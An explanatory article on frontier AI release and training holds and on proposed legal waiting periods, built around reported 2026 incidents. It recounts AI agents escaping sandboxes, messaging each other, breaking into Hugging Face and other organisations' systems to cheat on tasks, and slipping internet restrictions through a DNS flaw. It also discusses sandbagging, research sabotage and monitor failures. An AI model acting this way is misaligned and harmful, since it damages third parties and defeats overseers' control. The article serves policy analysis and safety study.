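# Time pressure and delay in decisions to release powerful AI systems

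## Release decisions and the incidents of 2026

A release decision is an AI company's choice of whether, when and to whom to make a new model available outside the company. The choice matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability of their time, because nobody yet has much experience of how they behave. Companies usually decide under time pressure, because rivals are preparing their own models, investors and customers expect a launch, and after an accident lawmakers and the public want an answer soon. Waiting gives a company time for tests and repairs, but it costs money and keeps a useful product from the people who would use it. People therefore disagree about how long a company should wait, and about who or what should end the wait.

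The dispute became practical in the summer of 2026, when several companies disclosed that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, responded with a series of holds. A hold is any decision not to train, use or release a model for now, regardless of what ends it.

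### Who decides, and on what evidence

Three bodies take part in OpenAI's release decisions. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model. Company executives, who are also responsible for revenue and launch dates, make the final decision to approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The group may advise approval, more testing or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

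Companies write these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The evidence for a release decision comes first from the company's own tests, in which staff measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, then write up the results. OpenAI uses such reports in its deployment decisions and planned to publish them with each launch, according to The Decoder, which also noted press accounts that the company had shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Tests can miss serious problems. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment (behaviour at odds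 with what the developers intended) as severe as the incidents revealed.

Outside evaluators, some governmental and some private, provide a second view. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes Anthropic's work with two government bodies. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four private evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them access to unreleased models, training data and staff, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Apollo, for instance, may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or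 Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo's team of six will also need four months, far longer than most of the holds OpenAI and Anthropic imposed in 2026.

The harm from a mistaken release depends partly on whether the company can withdraw the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a user, add a filter or withdraw the model, though withdrawal only prevents further use and does not undo what the model has already done. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), anyone who downloads them can copy them, run them privately and remove the safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies.

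### What a delay can block

A company can postpone a model's public release, its internal deployment, or the next training run. Public release is the most visible of these. Internal deployment is use of the model inside the company that built it, including for research on later models. OpenAI separates research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

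*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, IT之家's Chinese summary of that policy, notes that internal deployment brings its own risks because employees may connect a model to the internet and to the company's messages and code. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. OpenAI described another model that, during an internal evaluation, often kept looking for ways around the limits of its test environment where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

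Training poses a separate hazard because much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. The tasks often involve running code or using other tools, so a model can do damage before its training is finished. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

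A rule that governs only public release would therefore leave a lot uncovered. It would not have stopped the July incident, which was carried out mainly by a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations to test how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had cut the test environment off from the internet and, to measure what the models could do, applied fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out of the environment, left messages for one another and looked for help with their tasks on other companies' systems. Starting on 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited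 amount of private data. Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the agents also reached four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI's investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to cheat. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents seldom gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible, and some turned to riskier methods as they worked longer.

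Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, the security team began investigating an outage that agents had caused. It repaired the affected service and let the evaluations resume, but the people in charge of that response did not know about the messages. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, the day the company finished its repair, and the worst of the incident came after that.

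OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, the company refined that system with knowledge of this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other companies then found cases of their own. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The earliest case dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Office of Representative Casar pressed the company on this timing in a letter, arguing that nothing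 in Anthropic's reply suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Meta reported on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company after an outside testing firm mistakenly left internet access open. On 18 September, and only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing passwords. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own cyber tests, most involving Anthropic's Mythos 5.

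OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, while Anthropic's and Meta's passed through a gap that people had left open. Incidents of the second kind are easier to prevent, but that offers little reassurance about how the models behaved once they were through. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), urged all frontier companies to act as if the July incident had happened to them.

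### The holds that followed

OpenAI first paused frontier-model inference (running a trained model) in its research clusters wherever a model could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each piece of work separately before letting it resume. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company disclosed a broader measure, a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. It cited the July incident and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model not involved in the incident, might reach the Critical level for cyberattack skills.

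During the two-week pause in August, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring, which is ongoing, takes roughly 20% of the computing power used for the inference it covers. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company reported the two-week pause after it was over and did not name a test that had determined when to end it. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, with no end date, while it gathered evidence about the models' behaviour from smaller runs.

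Anthropic's halt in August covered evaluations as well as training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company reported that it had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It restarted the internal tests after adding a classifier (an automated detector) that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. Outside testers had to commit to new practices, including checking before each test that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved. Anthropic also stopped using its higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

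Evaluations can be dangerous to run, as became clear that summer, but they also produce the evidence a company uses to decide whether to release a model. A long pause meant to protect that decision would therefore leave the company with too little evidence to make it.

Some of the measures in Anthropic's post predated the events of July. Anthropic said its transfer of 150 product engineers to security work was part of an effort that began in early April, and that most teams had met the criteria for returning to their old work by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the transfer as news. That spring, Anthropic had also frozen changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for defects. According to Business Today, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told an interviewer that a security sprint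 had stopped a quarter of the company's production engineering projects.

OpenAI's September pause was wider than the one in August. Business Standard reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on live internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case for the run (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) had assumed that the model could not reach the internet. An automatic stop also failed, and in the confusion staff did not end the run by hand until about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI permanently abandoned that model's training. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had confirmed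 the repair and tested the system further.

OpenAI announced the pause within hours of another disclosure, on 25 September, that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI's own report links the pause to the run of 20 September, although the timing suggested a connection to the agents' activity on those websites.

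The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI made this public on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said the pause lasted 11 days, a figure that The Tribune repeated in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Counting back 11 days from the restart gives 20 September, when staff stopped the single run. The general pause came later and was announced only about six days before the restart. In the interval, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI says that it fixed the weaknesses before it resumed, and it made its own judgement that the system was ready. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported on 22 October that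 they had found further vulnerabilities in a review earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's repairs to those.

OpenAI and Anthropic announced these holds after the July incident:

| Date (2026) | What the company held | Length | Stated reason | What ended it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From late July | OpenAI: research inference with code execution or internet tools | Varied; some work still paused on 26 August | Containment after the July incident | Review of each workload under new controls | OpenAI |
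| Disclosed 18 August | OpenAI: RL training on latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Time to secure research systems and extend monitoring | No stated test | OpenAI |
| Disclosed 18 August | OpenAI: largest planned RL run | Open-ended; still on hold on 26 August | Need for more evidence of alignment | To end once smaller runs had supplied that evidence | OpenAI |
| August | OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Varied; much still paused on 18 August | Possible Critical cyber capability | Transfer of each workload to a more secure environment | OpenAI |
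| August | Anthropic: cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Internal: brief. External: over by 31 August | Unauthorised access during tests | New detector; new rules for testers | Anthropic |
| August | Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Same incidents | New detector; manual review for some | Anthropic |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of most capable models | 11 days by OpenAI's count | Agent reached the internet | Repairs and further attack tests | The Tribune |
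| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | Unauthorised behaviour | Had not ended by 18 November | OpenAI |
| After 19 November | Anthropic: training of its latest model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | Progress to be judged in January | KTVU |

No law set the length of any of these holds, and there are four positions on whether one should. Supporters of a fixed waiting period want the law to require a minimum number of calendar days, set before anyone has assessed the model. Supporters of a conditional hold would keep a model back until it meets stated safety conditions, however long that takes. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner took a similar view, arguing that pacing means "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars rather than a fixed delay, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Supporters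 of staged release would let successively larger groups use the model, or switch on its functions a few at a time, with a new decision before each step. Opponents of any mandated delay would leave the timing to the companies. President Trump gave one of their main reasons in September, when he refused to go "putting on brakes" while the United States leads China.

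## A waiting period fixed by law

The companies that paused work in 2026 decided for themselves when to stop and restart. A legal waiting period would take part of that decision from them, because lawmakers would set its length before anyone knew how a model performed or how badly its developer wanted to use it.

The best-known proposal comes from Amodei (2026), who heads a company that the law would bind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, outlines a possible federal statute for frontier developers. Its waiting period would restrict what a company does with a new model internally, but would not by itself delay the model's release to customers.

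### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's trial

Amodei is concerned about recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to build better ones. He treats it as a spectrum. At one end, engineers ask a model to write code that filters training data, as Anthropic's engineers have done for years. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human taking part or understanding the work. Amodei thinks that this extreme form may soon be possible and that no company should attempt it.

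Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period would bar a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" from helping to improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified government agency could extend the period substantially, according to the passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that safety work would be exempt. The wait is meant to give researchers more time for safety tests and security improvements, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

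Besides the waiting period, Amodei's outline would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. It would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also wants existing liability to remain in force for companies that comply, so a company that had waited the full period could still be sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

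Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to improve later ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Alignment, security and safety work can start immediately. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to keep the rule.

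Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data. The delay will last at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Unlike the 14-day rule, which postpones one use of an existing model, this delay postpones the creation of a new one.

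### The case for a fixed number of days

AI companies already rely on their models for research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of scientific progress, but the increase suggests that much of the work now involves a model.

If each model speeds up work on the next, people have less and less time to examine each one. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay from February 2026, put the interval between new models at three to four months, down from six to nine, and suggested that it might fall to one or two. A misaligned model could subtly damage the research. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* lists altering a few numbers, burying inconvenient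 results and steering researchers toward false leads as examples. A compulsory wait gives people time to find such a model before it shapes its successor. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

Supporters prefer a fixed number of days to a judgement of readiness because a number leaves less to argue about. OpenAI, for example, ended its September pause when it judged its own repairs sufficient. Under a statutory period, an executive who wanted to move sooner could not do so by persuading colleagues.

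The same reasoning applies to regulators. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies would press risk assessors to find their models safe, and that it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. A government could also use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked, and the company might never be able to prove the bias. The group therefore saw an advantage in numerical limits, which apply to everyone and make cheating easier to recognise.

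A law would also bind competitors. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that companies that all favour a slowdown may still refuse to go first, because rivals can win customers, investors and researchers every week that one company holds back. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A private agreement to slow down would also face legal obstacles. In September Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

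To persuade sceptics, the AI Futures Project also argues that keeping new models out of AI research for a few months barely slows a company down if those models contribute little to the research. The rule slows a company considerably only if they contribute a great deal, which is when the group thinks extra time is worth most. People who disagree about how fast AI can improve itself could therefore accept the same law.

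Some pressure remains even when the length of the wait is fixed. A company that cannot shorten the wait can still argue that its model is not "significantly" more capable, or that the work it wants to do counts as safety research. The rule's effectiveness depends on how precisely the law defines those terms.

### One design, step by step

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published on 11 November, gives a more detailed version. A company could use a checkpoint (a version of a model's weights saved during training) internally only for safety testing until a set number of days after it had filed the checkpoint's hash with an auditor.

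A legislature would first choose the number of days. The proposed wait starts at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models have faults that take longer to surface. Some of these faults appear only when many agents work together, when a task runs for a long time, or when a model keeps a memory of earlier work.

The developer would then save checkpoints throughout training. For each one, it would compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and send it to the auditor. Changing the weights changes the hash, so the auditor could later confirm that the model in use matched the hash on file without holding a copy of the model. The developer would test the checkpoint under special rules until the waiting period ended, and could then deploy it widely inside the company.

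Suppose the period is 10 days. If the company files a checkpoint on 1 March and a better one on 8 March, its researchers can use the first from 11 March and the second from 18 March. The waits overlap and training continues throughout, so research never stops, but the researchers work with models that are at least 10 days old.

In the post, annawang considers a stricter rule that would also stop the company from training the next checkpoint, and rejects it for two reasons. Developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing if each one interrupted training. They would also keep improving their algorithms during the interruption, which could make the jump to the next model larger.

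The law would cover a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the waiting period. Models below a certain absolute level of capability would be exempt, so that the many harmless ones would not have to wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, but the proposal does not specify its size.

In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint to respond to one specific incident. For example, a harmful model might already be causing damage while its developer has a newly trained, patched model that could counter it. A standards body or the legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission within a set number of days.

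Because this design exempts training and testing, the waiting period would not have covered much of what went wrong in 2026. The OpenAI agent that reached the internet on 20 September was in a training run, and continuing to train a checkpoint does not count as internal use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a cybersecurity evaluation, which would probably count as safety testing, although the special rules for testing might have helped. A waiting period mainly guards against a company using a model in its daily work and research before anyone has examined and understood it.

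### The same clock on public release

Some people would delay public release without restricting development. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion article, compared AI companies to drug makers, which may develop dangerous compounds in the laboratory but must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. On this view, a company could freely train new models and use them internally while the public waited for safety tests.

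The comparison assumes that a system kept inside the laboratory cannot cause harm outside it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued against that assumption eighteen months before the Hugging Face incident. Internal use can lead to misuse or loss of control, and thieves can steal the weights of a model that no customer has used. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the July incident was like a new airplane crashing into people on the ground during a test flight.

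Applying the waiting period to release would also reverse the order in which people get access. Under Amodei's rule, a company could sell a model while its own capability researchers were still waiting to use it. The AI Futures Project regards this as a benefit because society would have time to react to a model before it sped up the development of the next. Under a release delay, the company would have the best model to itself for two or three months, and outsiders would know less about how capable AI had become. *Beware delaying public deployment*, by a writer for the same group in AI Futures Notes, warns against such delays unless development and internal use slow down as well. It cites Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos from the public for at least four months.

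A release delay protects the public from misuse by customers, which a limit on research use does not. But the developer loses sales during the delay, whereas a company under Amodei's rule can keep selling. The two policies would also affect the United States' lead over China differently, because Chinese developers learn from American models once they are public, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explained. ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing, because they leave the growth of capabilities unchanged.

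A legislature worried about both misuse and runaway research would therefore need two clocks, and could set them to different lengths.

### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI progress might accelerate as AI takes over more AI research. Lifland, who works on it, used it to estimate the effects of Amodei's measures. Gould and Bostock ran the same model separately, with superintelligence as the milestone.

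| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
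| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The gains are modest because research continues during the wait. Scientists keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly behind the new one. Later milestones are still delayed by more than the wait itself, presumably because each generation of models arrives a little later and so starts helping with the next one later.

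The six-week delay has even less effect, because it postpones the start of one training run while Anthropic's researchers continue to improve algorithms and run experiments. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger than in the model. He estimates that the 14-day rule would matter more than the training delay that made headlines, if Anthropic followed the rule throughout the period of rapid progress.

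Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that the law took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so the real effect would probably be smaller. The figures are also medians of wide ranges, and Lifland calls them highly uncertain. The two sets of results don't confirm each other, because they come from the same model and share any mistakes in it. Members of the AI Futures Project also disagree about the starting point, with median forecasts for the full automation of software engineering ranging from 2027 to 2030.

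Even so, the estimates fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for. In September he wrote that this much time before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to advance alignment. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but recommends a longer one. The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested that companies wait at least nine months after training a model before using it for AI research.

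Even a longer waiting period, on its own, would let a company resume using a model when the period ended, whether or not it had fixed the problem. If a company caught its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself, for example, the AI Futures Project would want the company to withdraw the model until it had a remedy.

### Starting the clock and counting advances

Training has no obvious last day, so a law would need to define when the wait begins. A developer might finish pretraining a model in January and continue with reinforcement learning until March. If the wait started at the first checkpoint, a 60-day period could end before the model had acquired the skills that worried people. If it started at the final checkpoint, any late change to the model would restart it, so a company that found a safety fault on day 50 would have a reason not to fix it.

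A third possibility, mentioned in annawang's proposal, is to start the waiting period from any checkpoint sufficiently similar to the one the developer eventually deploys. The developer could then make small repairs without restarting the wait, but someone would have to judge which checkpoints are similar enough.

A company might also avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into small ones. Suppose a law covered any model that scored at least 10 points above its predecessor on some index of capability. A developer could train four models, each 5 points better than the last, and gain 20 points without waiting. The rule in annawang's design compares each model with a baseline, the last model to complete its wait. The first of the four would still avoid the wait, but the second would score 10 points above the baseline and have to wait.

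This fix depends on honest measurement. A developer could train its models to do badly on the relevant tests, a practice called sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by using AI to search the developer's research for signs of the deception. A rule based only on a model's age, such as the nine-month limit, would not require anyone to measure capability, but it would treat a trivial update and a major advance alike.

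### Safety work and capability work

The exemption for safety research creates a harder problem. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful as a researcher. The AI Futures Project expects most research to have both effects, and a regulator will always know less about the research than the company does. Ideally the group would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to exploit.

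The group proposes that companies set aside a minimum share of their computing power for safety research and publish the results and most of the code. Publication might discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety work, because they would pay for the research and give their competitors the benefits. The group acknowledges that companies might also keep their best algorithms out of such research to avoid revealing them, which would make the safety work less relevant.

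An auditor would also need detailed records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company might keep them. It would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, which model and data it used and which research jobs a model went on to launch. Automated classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs. Anything that improved capabilities would count as capability work, even if it also improved safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

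Dean and Larsen designed this system to limit the share of computing power that goes to capability research, but they suggest that it could also verify waiting periods. The log would show whether a model still in its waiting period had contributed to a research job. They concede that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, and estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size may be tolerable for a cap on computing power, but it is more worrying for a waiting period because a new model might need very little computing power to suggest an important experiment.

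A company could also get around the rule through its customers. If it can sell a model that its own researchers may not use, a customer could use the model to produce training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project identified this loophole in its own plan to limit computing power, and proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside.

### Whether outsiders can verify a delay

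The technology blog Tech Trenches immediately objected to Anthropic's voluntary delays. *Same Song, New Ticker* says that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic itself decides when its security is good enough to proceed. The post makes the same complaint about the 14-day rule, because Anthropic draws the line between safety work and capability work. It does accept that Anthropic postponed something, because the company mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

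Making the wait compulsory by law would not by itself solve this problem. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* contrasts limits on AI self-improvement with the Cold War treaties that limited missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from the outside as one answering customers' questions.

Verification therefore has to happen inside the company, and Amodei proposes using embedded evaluators. According to thezvi, OpenAI will show such evaluators model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems as each assessment requires under its agreements of November 2026, which is much of what an auditor would need to enforce a waiting period. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

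Apollo, however, is to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. Checking the date each model entered research use would be a separate task, and a simpler one if the company had to file a hash in advance, because the auditor would have a dated record that the company could not later revise.

### What existing rules require

The rules that applied to frontier developers in 2026 dealt mainly with disclosure and testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to specifying a length of time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. This guidance covers how long evaluators should have and does not bar a company from using the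 model in the meantime.

The European code recommends 20 business days, or four weeks. METR had about that long between receiving access to GPT-5 and the model's release in August 2025, apparently the longest documented period among the recent models that miclchen reviewed. Anthropic's 14-day rule is half as long as the code's period, and Amodei's 60 to 90 days would be two to three times as long.

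California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, rely on published safety frameworks and reports. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model, so the developer can do both on the same day. Both laws also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, generally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but these apply after an incident has occurred.

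The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the accord.

Congress had other bills before it. In July 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would turn much of the Californian and New York approach into federal law. In *AI #179 Part 2*, written before he had studied the full text, Mowshowitz lists reports on models, incidents and the risks of internal use, and a new emergency power to shut systems down, but does not mention a waiting period. The bill would also permanently prevent states from enforcing their own rules in this area, whereas Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Representative Greg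 Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and Casar renewed his call for it on the day Amodei's essay appeared, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

The federal government had already delayed releases without a statute of this kind. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity and AI that created a nominally voluntary testing programme. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, argued that the order was in practice a licensing system. The administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Officials had set neither a number of days nor a safety standard, so a company could not know how long it would have to wait before releasing its model to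 the general public, or what it needed to prove.

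## Holding a model until safety conditions are met

Supporters of a conditional hold want the safety conditions for ending it written down before it begins, to avoid the uncertainty that surrounded Fable and GPT-5.6.

Their main argument is that the passage of time is not evidence that a model is safe. A model left on a server for 60 days is no safer unless somebody has worked on it. If testers find a serious fault on day 59, a fixed 60-day waiting period still ends the next day. If they establish in the first week that the model is harmless, users still wait more than seven weeks for no reason. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared AI companies to carmakers, saying that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a vehicle knowing that its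 brakes sometimes fail.

A conditional hold also encourages safety work because better safeguards bring the release forward, while a company under a fixed wait gains nothing by finishing its tests early. The AI Futures Project pointed out in August that a well-run system of conditional holds would give companies a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient.

### From threshold to decision

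A conditional hold usually starts from a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack skills is one example. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a model at that level could, with the right tools and access, find new security flaws and work out how to attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

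When a model crosses the threshold, the company must put certain safeguards in place, such as stronger isolation or closer monitoring, and hold the model until it can show that they are adequate. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found conditions for halting development and deployment in all of them. The policies also specified when to test models, typically during training and before and after deployment.

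The company then has to present its evidence, and many researchers want it to do so in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) puts the burden on developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the debate about applying them to frontier AI as "nascent". In 2024 Anthropic published only sketches of safety cases. It estimated that a full one could run to hundreds of pages and thought it should ideally conclude with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

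A safety case for a training run might argue that the model cannot reach the internet, that a monitor would notice if it did, and that staff would then stop the run in time. In OpenAI's run of 20 September, only the monitor worked. According to Mint, the monitor raised an alert 15 minutes after the agent got out through a flaw in the handling of DNS, the system that translates web addresses. A written safety case lets other people challenge such assumptions before the run begins.

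Someone must decide whether the evidence is good enough. In November, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear whether the group reviews every decision. The group, the executives who can overrule it, and the board committee above those executives are all part of OpenAI or its foundation.

### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level, so it stopped any work on Astra that fell short of a new security standard. It also held back its largest planned RL run until it had "more evidence of alignment", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. That condition identifies a subject to investigate but does not set a test that a model could pass or fail.

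The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. In the first days of September, the company confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level and began releasing it, starting with a limited set of customers.

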